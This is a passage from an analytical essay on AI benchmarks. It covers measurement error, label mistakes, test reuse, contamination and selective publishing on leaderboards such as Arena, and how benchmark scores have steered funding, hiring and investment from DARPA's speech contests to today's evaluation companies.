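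Many tests also give less precise scores than their number of questions suggests, because the questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions wrong. Miller used results from Anthropic's models to calculate DROP's standard error, and got 1.34 points after allowing for this grouping, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula.

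Many leads on published leaderboards are too small to show that one model is better than the next. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant. The German public-sector benchmark *MÖVE* (2026) covers 39 models, but results on its public datasets distinguished only 26% of neighbouring pairs for summarising and 24% for answering questions. Adding its internal datasets, one of which has just 40 items, lowered these figures to 18% and 5%.

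When a language model grades a test, its grading adds further error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) compared the improvements that papers claim on such tests with the measurement error. Only MT-Bench appeared often enough for a direct comparison, and its 17 claimed improvements, a small sample, were roughly as large as the error. Reporting was also poor, as only about 20% of 92 papers that compared systems on model-graded tests stated whether they had repeated the evaluation.

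Luck can't explain long-run progress, such as the fall in the winning ImageNet error from 28.2% to 6.7% in four years. Luck matters much more for a single paper, particularly if reviewers ask whether a method beats the record. Suppose ten teams each submit a method that is exactly as good as the record holder's. Each of the eleven methods is equally likely to get the top score, so there is a 10 in 11 chance that somebody sets a new record without any progress.

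Developers have a related problem when they use small trial runs to choose between designs. *Signal and Noise* (2025) used 375 models to compare the signal and noise of 30 benchmarks. Signal is how well a benchmark separates better models from worse ones, and noise is how much a model's score varies between training steps. Benchmarks with more signal relative to noise were more reliable for choosing between designs. Averaging a model's results from several points in its training reduced the noise.

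### Mistakes in the answer key

Adding questions to a benchmark reduces the effect of luck but doesn't help if the answer key is wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked the labels in ten popular datasets. A program flagged suspicious labels, and five paid workers looked at each flagged item. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five supported it.

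In ImageNet's validation set, which most researchers use as the test set, they found 2,916 wrong labels among 50,000 images, or about 6%. The average error rate across the ten datasets was at least 3.3%. In 597 of the 2,916 ImageNet cases, the original label was not clearly wrong, because most workers thought that both it and the program's suggestion fitted the picture.

When Northcutt and colleagues corrected or removed the bad labels in ImageNet and in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, the ranking of models did not change. But larger models tended to reproduce the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, because they had learned the systematic mistakes in the data. With enough bad labels, the worse model would therefore get the higher standard score. The researchers estimate that on corrected ImageNet labels, the small network ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50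 if the prevalence of mislabelled images rose by 6%.

Theoretical work on noisy labels is more reassuring about rankings. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the best way to rank models with unreliable annotators is to collect one label per item, even if some labels are wrong. The labour saved can go into labelling more items.

Label errors matter most near the top of the scale. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* puts the accuracy of current methods on MNIST's handwritten digits at about 99.87%, or 13 mistakes in 10,000. Northcutt and colleagues found 15 wrong labels in the same test set. A program that disagreed with all 15 would be marked wrong at least 15 times, so one marked wrong only 13 times must agree with at least two of the wrong labels. Each further correct mark raises that minimum by one, and a perfect score would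 require agreeing with all 15.

### The warning about reusing a test

Suppose a team repeatedly changes its leaflet program and keeps each change that raises its test score. Some of these changes will help only with the questions on that test. After hundreds of rounds, the program may do well on the test but no better on new leaflets than before, a problem called adaptive overfitting. Statisticians traditionally advised keeping the test set hidden and using it once, but AI researchers put theirs online. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10 alone, and each may involve many unpublished tests.

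Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much reusing a test set can inflate a score. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and one of two labels assigned at random, so no method could truly predict the labels with better than 50% accuracy. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that happened to correlate with the label in both sets, combined the 500 strongest to predict the label, and reported an accuracy of over 63% on the same test set.

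*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studied the same danger in public contests and found that the error in an ordinary leaderboard's scores can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Suppose a contest has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and an entrant who knows nothing submits 100 sheets of random answers. Each sheet scores about 50%, give or take 1.6 points. The entrant reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, so that all 100 are slightly better than chance, and then takes the majority answer to each question. The combined sheet should score about 60%. With 400 random sheets it would score about 69%, but the entrant would still get half of any new questions wrong.

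Their remedy is a leaderboard that publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so entrants learn nothing from small fluctuations. With $k$ submissions and $n$ questions, the worst-case error is proportional to $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$, up to smaller terms, so it grows very slowly with the number of submissions. Dwork and colleagues proposed a similar system that usually reports only whether a result from the training data also holds on the held-out data, and adds random noise when it has to reveal more.

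### What happened when researchers rebuilt the tests

Researchers had been competing on ImageNet for five years by the time of these warnings. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues then built the new test sets described earlier, on which models scored lower but ranked in much the same order (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Accuracy on the new ImageNet test set was 11 to 14 points lower than on the original.

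Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell because the new pictures were slightly harder, not because of adaptive overfitting. If repeated tuning to the old test had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most rounds of tuning, but they lost less. AlexNet's accuracy, from 2012, fell by 12.5 points (from 56.5% to 44.0%), and that of the best model in the study fell by 10.7 (from 82.9% to 72.2%). Each extra point on the old ImageNet test went with 1.1 extra points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.7.

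*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why. ImageNet's creators had kept pictures in which most workers recognised the named object. Recht and colleagues tried to choose equally recognisable pictures, but estimated this from about ten workers per picture. Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to matching a pile of fair coins with a pile of trick coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that landed heads each time, the two piles look identical, but the fair coins will still land tails on half of later flips. In the same way, some unclear pictures got into the new test because the few workers who saw them happened to recognise them.

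When 40 workers judged each picture, an average of 85.2% recognised the object in pictures from the old test, compared with 80.7% for the new one. After correcting for this difference, Engstrom and colleagues could explain all but 3.6 points (±1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop in scores. More than two-thirds of the apparent failure therefore came from how the new test was made.

Two image datasets might be unusual, so Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 Kaggle contests in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Kaggle divides each test set in two. Entrants see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, and the private part decides the winner. If entrants had overfitted to the public part, they should have done worse on the private part. In the contests scored by accuracy, the two scores were usually almost the same, and even among the top tenth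 of submissions they typically differed by less than one point. The exceptions had unusual test sets, such as one with only 90 public examples and another based on brain recordings from seven people. The best submissions' scores did differ more than chance would explain, so some overfitting probably occurred, but it was small.

The theorists calculated how much an entrant could gain in the worst case. Most real entrants are trying to build a good model, not to extract the answers, and many use the same standard software. The worst-case gain is also smaller when each question has more possible answers, as Feldman and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. Each ImageNet question has 1,000 possible answers.

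In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt also supports trusting rankings over scores with a more demanding experiment. His group built ImageNot, a dataset that matches ImageNet in size and number of categories but is otherwise as different as they could make it. A program chose the pictures from the web by how similar their surrounding captions were to the category, and nobody checked them by hand. When the researchers trained the best-known network designs from scratch on ImageNot, the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, with similar relative improvements from one to the next.

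Researchers competed intensely to raise ImageNet scores for most of a decade, and better designs still scored higher. This is strong evidence against a simple reading of Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target.

### When the answers are in the training data

The ImageNet result depends on every team training on the same pictures. Language models train on huge amounts of text from the internet, and Hardt points out that nobody outside the company that built a model knows what text it was trained on. If that text includes test questions with their answers, the test is contaminated. The Kaggle evidence doesn't apply to contaminated tests, because the Kaggle contestants never saw the answers.

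Suppose someone posts 180 of the 900 original leaflet questions online with the correct answers, and a model that would otherwise get 78% right memorises them. It now gets all 180 right and 78% of the other 720, for a total of 82.4%. A better model that gets 80% without having seen the answers drops to second place. Leaks that helped every model equally would not change the ranking, but companies collect different text at different times, so there is no reason to expect equal help.

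A company can also prepare a model for a test without copying any of the questions, for instance by training it on many similar multiple-choice exercises. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this "training on the test task" from contamination. Such training may teach a real skill, but it still distorts comparisons with models that had less practice. Hardt suggests giving every model the same practice material just before the test, which requires access to the models and extra computing for each one.

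### Publishing the best of many results

Luck distorts scores more when developers can choose which results to publish. Suppose a company submits ten equally good variants of a model to Arena, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the ten ratings will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so publishing only that one will overstate the model's rating by about 15 points. With 27 variants, the figure is about 20 points. In the Arena ranking from September 2026, the whole top ten fell within 15 points.

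The ratings of leading models are more precise than this because they rest on many more votes. If the five-point margin in that ranking is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 2.5 points, and choosing the best of ten would add only about four points. New votes after a model's release would also reduce any advantage from lucky early votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena had let some companies test many model variants privately and publish only the ones they liked. The study covered 243 models and about two million votes. It identified 27 private variants from Meta in the lead-up to Llama 4's release and ten from Google between January and March 2025, but none from academic laboratories.

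The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model themselves. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four models from other companies or laboratories in between. The margins of error were about 20 points, so chance easily explains the gap, which means a model can rise several places without being any better. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

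Part of that second gap may be real, because a company that releases whichever version voters prefer has released a better model by Arena's standard. The comparison is still unfair to a competitor that could submit only one version. The size of the typical advantage is uncertain. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another, which can't both be right for the same set-up.

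Private testing also gives companies more of the requests that visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights received a combined 29.7%. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic test made from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but there was limited benefit on other tasks. This is roughly what we would expect from Goodhart's law.

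Arena's operators rejected the accusation of unfairness. They said that any developer may submit models and that a company which chooses to run more tests does not wrong the others. They also said it makes no sense to list scores for unreleased models that the public can't use. Singh and several co-authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, as their paper acknowledges.

The reply answers the charge of favouritism better than it answers the statistical problem. Even if every developer knew about private testing, a company that tried 27 variants and published one would still have an inflated rating compared with a company that tried two. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every result, including those of private variants, and limiting how many private variants a company can test at once, for example to three.

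### How much of a benchmark would a cheat need?

A developer could also deliberately train on the test. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many parts of a benchmark a model would have to train on to reach first place, assuming it then gets a perfect score on those parts and its scores on the rest don't change. The number depends heavily on how the benchmark combines its scores.

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. A model whose average is five points behind the leader's needs 57 × 5 = 285 more points in total to catch up. If it scores 40% on its weakest subjects, training on the test questions for one of them can add 60 points, so cheating on five subjects is enough. The mean win rate instead gives a model credit on each subject for the share of models it matches or beats. The size of its lead on a subject doesn't matter, so a huge gain on a few subjects is worth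 much less.

For each model on two benchmarks, the researchers found the smallest number of subjects or tasks that would put it on top. These are the medians:

| How the benchmark combines scores | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of subjects, pair by pair | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

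Strong models could come first with less training than these figures suggest. When models are ranked by mean score, three of the 22 MMLU models (14%) could come first by training on five subjects or fewer. Only one could when they are ranked by mean win rate, and it must be the model already in first place, which needs no such training.

Real cheating would probably work less well than this, because leaked questions may raise a score only partly and can make a model worse at other tasks. The mean win rate also has a drawback, since a model's result depends on which other models it is compared with. Partly for this reason, HELM, an evaluation project that had used the mean win rate from the start, switched to mean scores for a new leaderboard in 2025.

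### Accurate scores on the wrong test

A score can mislead even without luck, leaks or cheating if the test lacks construct validity, meaning that it doesn't accurately measure the ability it is named for. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, warns that such tests can lead to unsupported claims, misdirected research and poorly grounded policy. It ends with a checklist for benchmark designers.

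Social scientists have long compared tests with each other to check what they measure. Suppose the pharmacists present their leaflet test as a measure of medication safety. Its scores should correlate with scores on other tests of medication safety (convergent validity), and more strongly than with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). If leaflet scores have a correlation of 0.9 with a general reading test and only 0.4 with how rarely a system gives dangerous advice, the leaflet test mostly measures reading. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these two checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

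Benchmarks with similar names can fail the first check. Diddee and colleagues (2026), cited by Gordienko and colleagues, found that benchmarks that seem to measure the same ability can rank models in different orders. When two such benchmarks disagree, at least one must be measuring something other than what people take it to measure. Safety tests can fail the second check if their scores mostly follow general ability.

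*MÖVE* found that adding internal datasets to the public ones significantly changed the summarising scores of 30 of the 39 models and the question-answering scores of 23. Some of the change may only reflect how hard the internal datasets are. But the ranking changed too, so a German public authority that relied on the public tests alone might have chosen a different model.

### How quickly tests wear out

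Saturation hides real progress. Benjamin Todd graded 18 months of AI predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Todd was more bullish than most and had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September.

Little is left to measure once scores approach the maximum. If the best model scores 94% on a 300-question test, it has made 18 mistakes, and the standard error is 1.4 points. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, about the average that Northcutt and colleagues found in older datasets, then up to nine of those 18 mistakes may be correct answers marked wrong. The order of the top few models would then depend mostly on luck and on errors in the key. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined were already saturated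 by their measure.

The usual response is to make a harder test, but this is becoming difficult. One proposal is a dynamic benchmark, to which people keep adding questions that current models get wrong. Hardt's group has proved that progress on such a benchmark can stall after a few rounds. Somebody also has to know the right answers. Models can be used as judges, but Hardt notes that they favour their own output. Statistical corrections exist, but when the models being judged are at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of answers checked by people.

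### Scores, rankings and the direction of research

An error that affects all systems about equally changes their scores but not their ranking. The harder pictures in the rebuilt ImageNet test had this effect, and label errors and most adaptive overfitting also have it at the levels researchers have measured. These errors matter to anyone who needs the score itself, such as a hospital deciding whether 84% is good enough, or a company that wants to announce that its model has scored higher than people.

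Rankings change when an error favours some systems over others. Chance reorders only systems with similar scores, and adding questions reduces its effect. Contamination and private testing can distort rankings more because they help particular developers, and a larger test doesn't necessarily remove the advantage. Once a benchmark is saturated, it can no longer rank the top systems, where competition is strongest.

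Of these problems, poor construct validity is the most likely to misdirect research, and it can do so even when the scores are accurate and the ranking is stable. If the leaflet test mostly measures reading, a team that wants to prevent dangerous advice will spend its time improving its model's reading. Private testing and saturation also waste effort, but mainly on small gains that a sceptical reader can discount. The ImageNot experiment is good evidence that work on one image-recognition benchmark carried over to very different pictures. Repeating it for language models would require retraining the leading ones from scratch on different text, which few organisations could afford.

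## How do benchmarks direct money, computing power and staff?

Few research groups can pay for large-scale AI training, so the people who fund it strongly influence what gets built. Many of these funders are not AI researchers and can't judge a method on its technical merits, but they can compare benchmark scores. US government officials began to rely on scores in the 1980s, after a decade of funding almost no research on speech recognition.

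### How speech recognition lost its funding and got it back

Koch and Peterson trace the loss of funding to John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs. Pierce wrote a pessimistic report on machine translation in 1966 and a much harsher letter about speech recognition to an acoustics journal in 1969. He compared speech recognition's appeal to funders with that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline". He also complained that researchers had spent a lot of time and money without gaining any clear knowledge, which made their work "an experience, not an experiment" (quoted in Mark Liberman's 2018 lecture *Language resources, intelligence, and community*).

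According to Koch and Peterson, Pierce's criticism largely ended interest in funding computational work on language from 1970 to 1986. The one exception was a last attempt at speech recognition with hand-written rules, from 1972 to 1975. Since that work was funded three years after Pierce's letter, its disappointing results may have discouraged funders as much as his criticism did.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, had no good way to tell whether such projects were working. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its early computing programmes, believed in funding "people, not projects", and in 1963 the agency gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $2.2 million (more than $20 million in 2023 dollars). The AI pioneer Edward Feigenbaum recalled that researchers knew very little about the military, so DARPA staff wrote the grants' military justifications, which the researchers never saw.

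In 1985 the DARPA programme manager Allen Sears had a small budget for speech recognition and wanted to measure what it bought. Sears proposed a contest in which teams would transcribe recordings they had not heard. The team that transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant, and every team would have to explain its method to DARPA and to its rivals. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body with no system in the contest, scored the entries.

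Suppose the best system gets 20% of words wrong in the first year, 15% in the second and 11% in the third. An official can put those numbers in a budget request, and a sceptical superior can understand them without knowing anything about acoustics. They show how much speech recognition improved for the money spent. But the contest doesn't measure whether recognising an extra four words in a hundred is worth the price to the armed forces.

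Charles Wayne, who had just moved to DARPA from the National Security Agency, ran the first contest in 1987 with only two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system built on hand-written rules. The company BBN Technologies entered a statistical system called a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings how likely each speech sound is to follow another and then picks the most probable words. BBN won narrowly, which could have been luck, but five more teams joined in 1988 and the statistical method won by a wide margin.

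Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, but computers had been too slow and recordings too scarce for the models to be of much use. The contests gave DARPA a reason to fund a method that linguists had dismissed.

It is harder to say how much of the later progress came from the contests. According to a summary in Interactive AI Magazine, Liberman and Wayne credit DARPA's clear numerical targets and shared method of testing, but also several years of steady funding, larger collections of data and much faster computers. Wayne ran the programme and had reason to emphasise the contests, which makes it more credible when he credits other causes too. There is better evidence that scores made the funding possible. Orr and Kang write that people at the time saw clear objectives and metrics as the only viable way to attract and justify money for the field.

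### What researchers gave up

Researchers who took the money gave up much of their control over what to work on. DARPA chose the problems, divided them into tasks and decided what counted as success. It also invited company laboratories to compete with universities. One speech researcher complained that it was "like being in first grade again", with somebody telling you exactly what to do and then testing you over and over. Some government agencies disliked the idea because they thought the whole subject was hopeless. They compared it to trying to turn water into gasoline, which you can't do however carefully you measure it.

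A sponsor's needs can shape research in subtle ways. An intelligence agency mostly wants foreign texts translated into English, while a software company that sells abroad wants English translated into other languages. Researchers who study how people understand speech may get no money from either, because a contest for the most accurate transcript doesn't reward their work.

Still, some laboratories joined the contests without DARPA funding. They presumably thought that the shared data and the chance to compare methods were worth the loss of freedom. Koch and Peterson argue that AI made its most dramatic progress after, and largely because, it let outsiders set its agenda. The progress did come afterwards, but computers and data also improved over those decades, and there is no AI field that kept its independence to compare with.

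### Prizes

Unlike a grant, which pays for work before anyone knows the result, a prize pays only the winner, so the sponsor can get a great deal of work for very little money. The Netflix contest for better film recommendations offered $1 million and attracted more than 50,000 people from 186 countries, in about 40,000 teams. That is about $25 per team, or $2.50 an hour if the average team spent only ten hours on the problem.

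Researchers from the telephone company AT&T led the winning team, and other entrants were academics and doctoral students. Many entrants were therefore working on Netflix's problem while other organizations paid their salaries or stipends. The data attracted them as well as the prize money, because Netflix released 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 customers at a time when researchers outside large companies rarely saw so much data.

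Newer contests also attract many entries for little prize money. In late 2023 Kaggle, which Google owns, was running a contest to detect whether a student or a language model had written an essay. The sponsors included the Gates Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. Orr and Kang report that 2,516 teams had made over 38,900 entries by that December, for prizes totaling a little over $110,000, or about $44 per team and less than $3 per entry. Getting so many entries for so little money is part of the appeal of prizes for safety benchmarks.

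Prizes have limits. People will enter for a small chance of winning if they need only a laptop and some spare evenings, but not if each attempt costs millions of dollars in computing. A sponsor also gets only what the metric measures, as Netflix found when it decided not to deploy the winning system.

### Hiring after the 2012 ImageNet contest

The 2012 ImageNet contest offered far less prize money than Netflix had, but it led to far more investment. Within two years of the Toronto team's win with a deep neural network, technology companies had hired several of the best-known researchers in the field. Google recruited Geoffrey Hinton, one of the team's three members. Facebook hired Yann LeCun in 2013 to start its AI laboratory, and Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014. Microsoft, which had fallen behind, began investing billions of dollars in OpenAI in 2019.

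Facebook's hiring of LeCun in 2013 is good evidence that the result mattered. The Toronto team had scaled up his 1989 design, and Facebook could have hired him for that design at any time since its founding. It did so only after the larger version had won a famous contest.

But the contest can't explain everything, since Google had already founded its deep learning group, Google Brain, in 2011. The chips and data that made the win possible would have made neural networks more useful to companies even without the contest. Google and Facebook earned their money from advertising, had billions of users and could profit from even slightly better predictions. I think the dates support, at most, the claim that the contest influenced when companies acted and whom they hired.

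Spending then shifted from government towards companies. Koch and Peterson report that the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. The two figures probably don't cover quite the same kinds of work, but the gap is large. Kenneth Church, who had directed language research at the Chinese company Baidu, told them that "NIST no longer matters".

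Universities stayed involved, as companies continued to publish papers and release datasets. This kept academics working on questions that interested the companies and trained future staff for them. According to Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, this openness did companies little harm in those years because their main advantage was their private data. The more important change is that a technology company may now pay for a benchmark, help to design it and then announce its own score, whereas DARPA did not compete in the contests it paid for.

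### Investors in a leaderboard

A ranking can itself become valuable. Arena, a website that ranks language models by visitors' votes, began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and its founders turned it into a company in April 2025.

| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | about $0.6 billion | no paid product yet |
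| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | over $100 million |

The first two amounts come from the company's announcement, published under its earlier name, LMArena. Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), a notice from the law firm that advised on the deal, gives the January valuation. The May 2025 figure follows from SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026), which reports that the valuation had tripled in seven months. The October figures are from *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), in the investment newsletter HedgeCo.

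"Annualised" revenue is usually one recent month multiplied by twelve, so $100 million means a little over $8 million a month. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) adds that customers pay for what they use and have no lasting subscription, so the revenue could fall quickly. The ratio of valuation to annualised revenue fell from about 57 in January to at most 31 in October.

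A leaderboard does not guarantee success with investors. Yupp, a start-up that also had the public compare models, raised $33 million but closed in March 2026.

Arena makes its money by selling detailed analyses of the votes to AI developers and to businesses that use AI, so some of its customers are companies it ranks. Felicis, the venture capital firm that led the January investment, describes Arena as the most reliable independent signal of what models can do, but Felicis has a financial interest in others believing this.

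Being paid by the companies you rank is a conflict of interest even if nobody pays for a better position. In its announcement, LMArena says that laboratories need "actionable feedback on how to improve their models". A developer that buys this feedback can learn why voters preferred a rival's model and adjust its next model to suit those voters. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, extra training on Arena data greatly improved a model's results on a test made from Arena requests, which suggests that such adjustments could work. A paying developer might then rise in the ranking without any favouritism, even if its model were not much better at anything else.

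### Who pays for the tests

FrontierMath is the best-known case of a developer paying for a benchmark. The research organisation Epoch AI hired mathematicians to write the problems. In December 2024 OpenAI promoted a new model, o3, using the model's score on FrontierMath. OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became public afterwards. Branford and Kraft (2026) write in *The Benchmark Trap* that the two organisations had agreed not to disclose the funding until o3's release, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems.

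Branford and Kraft go too far when they call this a scandal that "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". They present no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, and a test can be good even if a developer pays for the expensive expert mathematicians it needs. But readers of the o3 announcement could not take the connection into account, and once they knew about it, a verbal promise gave them little to rely on.

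A sponsor can also benefit without cheating. Suppose a company knows that its next model will be unusually good at mathematics but mediocre at reading medicine leaflets. If it pays for a hard mathematics test and nobody pays for a leaflet test, the published scores can all be accurate and still make the model look better overall than it is.

Data suppliers may also have a commercial interest in benchmarks. Scale AI, which sells human-checked training data to developers, helped to create *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very difficult academic questions. A test that current models fail gives researchers room to measure progress, but it also benefits a company selling data that developers might use to improve their scores. That interest is a reason to check the questions carefully, but not to discard them.

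### Paying for practice

Developers also spend money on material that resembles the tests. One example is the training environment, a simulated workplace in which a model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. A training environment has nearly the same parts as a benchmark. The pharmacists' leaflet test would become one if somebody wrote thousands of new leaflets and questions, had a program mark each answer, and used the marks to adjust the model.

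A model trained for a benchmark may learn a real skill or only how to score well on that test. Branford and Kraft report a suspicion that developers train models on examples chosen to closely resemble SWE-Bench, a benchmark in which models fix faults in real software. OpenAI has since published evidence that the training data of leading models also included some of SWE-Bench itself.

Mercor and Handshake supply people to write and check training material. The Next Web reports that Mercor's annualised revenue passed $1 billion in 2026, and that Handshake's rose from $550 million in January to nearly $1 billion in April. Arena's chief executive says that Arena competes with such companies "for the same dollar". Each of the two earned about ten times as much as Arena, so The Next Web's suggestion that evaluating AI may be nearly as lucrative as building it is hard to accept.

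These totals show that developers spend heavily on improving on poor results. They cover many kinds of work, from rating answers to writing examples, and don't separate out spending on training environments or on work that imitates a benchmark.

### What a score does for a product

Developers advertise their benchmark results. When Google introduced its Gemini models in 2023, it reported results on more than 50 benchmarks and claimed the state of the art on 30. It also claimed that a Gemini model was the first to beat human experts on MMLU, the exam with questions on 57 subjects. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all cite Arena rankings when they launch models.

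Companies would be unlikely to go to this trouble if they thought customers and investors ignored scores. The case of Meta's Llama 4, released in 2025, suggests how much scores can matter to a company. LeCun, by then no longer Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different versions of the model for different benchmarks. But this is only evidence that companies believe scores influence customers and investors. They may be wrong, since companies also spend money on advertisements that don't work.

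How buyers choose is less clear. Felicis says that businesses rely on outside evaluation for important decisions. But most of the eight academics whom Sadeghi et al. interviewed relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues. These academics were not corporate buyers, but unlike Felicis, they had no commercial interest in the answer.

Regulation may create a more dependable demand for scores. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Branford and Kraft interpret this as a requirement to benchmark. The Act does not specify a test, but companies will need some measurement to show that they comply, and whoever provides the accepted one will influence which products reach the market.

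The effect of a score on sales or share prices is very hard to isolate. Suppose a company releases a model with a record score, and its shares rise by 3% on a day when the market rises by 1%. The extra 2 percentage points might be due to the score. But on the same day investors also learned the model's price, what it can do and which customers have signed up, and they may have tried it themselves. It is also hard to tell whether a score increases adoption, because a better model tends to get both a higher score and more users. Raman and colleagues found that Arena ratings drew closer together while use on the OpenRouter service spread across more developers, but changes in the quality of the models could explain both.

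A more convincing comparison would use cases where the score changed but the product didn't, such as when an independent tester publishes a surprising result a month after launch or a leaderboard corrects a mistake. Near-ties would also help. If two models are two points apart on Arena and the margin of error is five, chance may have decided which came first. If the first-placed models in such pairs consistently won many more customers, the ranking itself would be the likely reason. The funding rounds, hires and launches described here don't allow these comparisons, so the case that scores influence private money rests on timing, anecdote and the claims of people with a stake in the matter.

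### Can success pay for more success?

If high scores attract capital, they could set off a loop in which capital buys computing power, computing power raises scores, and higher scores attract more capital. The second step, that computing power raises scores, has the strongest support. Koch and Peterson describe a simple pattern behind a decade of progress: larger networks with more data did better on benchmarks.

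The gains get more expensive, though. François Chollet, a software engineer known for his deep learning tools, told Koch and Peterson that the cost of training a leading model had risen from $1 million to $100 million, and that the results were "maybe 2X better". He expected further increases in spending to bring even smaller gains.

Whether the loop lets a leading laboratory keep pulling ahead depends on how strongly ability responds to spending and funding responds to ability. Suppose ability grows in proportion to spending raised to the power $\beta$, and funding grows in proportion to ability raised to the power $\alpha$. A laboratory that is 1% ahead then attracts about $\alpha$% more funding, which makes its next model about $\alpha\beta$% better still. The lead levels off if $\alpha\beta$ is less than 1, because each round adds less than the one before, but it grows faster with each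 round if $\alpha\beta$ is more than 1.

Taken literally, Chollet's remark means that 100 times the spending doubles ability, so

$$\beta=\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 100}\approx 0.15$$

The loop would then widen the lead without limit only if $\alpha$ were above 6.6, meaning that a model 1% better attracted more than 6.6% more funding. With $\alpha=3$, a laboratory that started 10% ahead of its rival would raise a third more money and use it to gain another 4%. As the loop repeated, its lead would level off at about 19%. These numbers are only an illustration, because "2X better" has no unit and nobody has measured $\alpha$. It could be high near the top of a ranking if investors care mostly about who is first.

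The shrinking gaps between the top models on Arena suggest that no developer has a runaway lead. However, most of the developers near the top can raise a great deal of money, so the loop may put them all ahead of other developers without letting any one of them pull away from the group.

### "The Benchmark Trap"

Branford and Kraft argue that the winners of benchmark competitions gain citations, downloads, prestige and public trust. As the cost of competing rises, these rewards go increasingly to wealthy laboratories. Those laboratories also create more and more of the popular benchmarks, which gives them growing influence over both the competitions and their rules.

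Their framework comes from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that ordinary social arrangements can cause injustice even when nobody intends it. A student who reports a score on a familiar benchmark does nothing wrong, and neither does a reviewer who wants to see one. But if everyone does this, researchers without much computing power are marginalized. Branford and Kraft consider the injustice avoidable, because the largest companies could change the system but have chosen to benefit from it.

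They describe several harms. One is that work by many people benefits only a few. A university group may find a small improvement and publish it, but a company with data centres and millions of customers is much better placed to profit from it. Another is exclusion. For example, the best-known benchmarks mostly test English, so researchers who work on languages with little digital text get little recognition even for excellent work. Researchers can also take part fully and still have no say in what counts as success.

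Arena gives reason to doubt that voting will fix this. Branford and Kraft cite critics who say that such sites collect free labour in the name of democracy. Visitors vote without pay, and Arena sells analyses of their votes. In return, visitors get free use of expensive models, and many may think that fair, but they have no control over the questions the site asks them or what happens to their answers.

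However, benchmarks are open to anyone, which is how the small Toronto team could win in 2012 and the pseudonymous Simon Funk could do well in the Netflix contest. With a good score, an unknown team can at least embarrass a funder who ignores it, which it couldn't do with a good idea alone.

Branford and Kraft accept that anyone can enter and that anyone can publish a new benchmark, but answer that only rich organisations can turn a result into a widely used product or make a new benchmark the standard. What happened after ImageNet partly supports them. Hinton's small team proved itself, and then he went to work for Google. This was presumably a reward for Hinton, not a harm, but it gave Google the benefit of the discovery.

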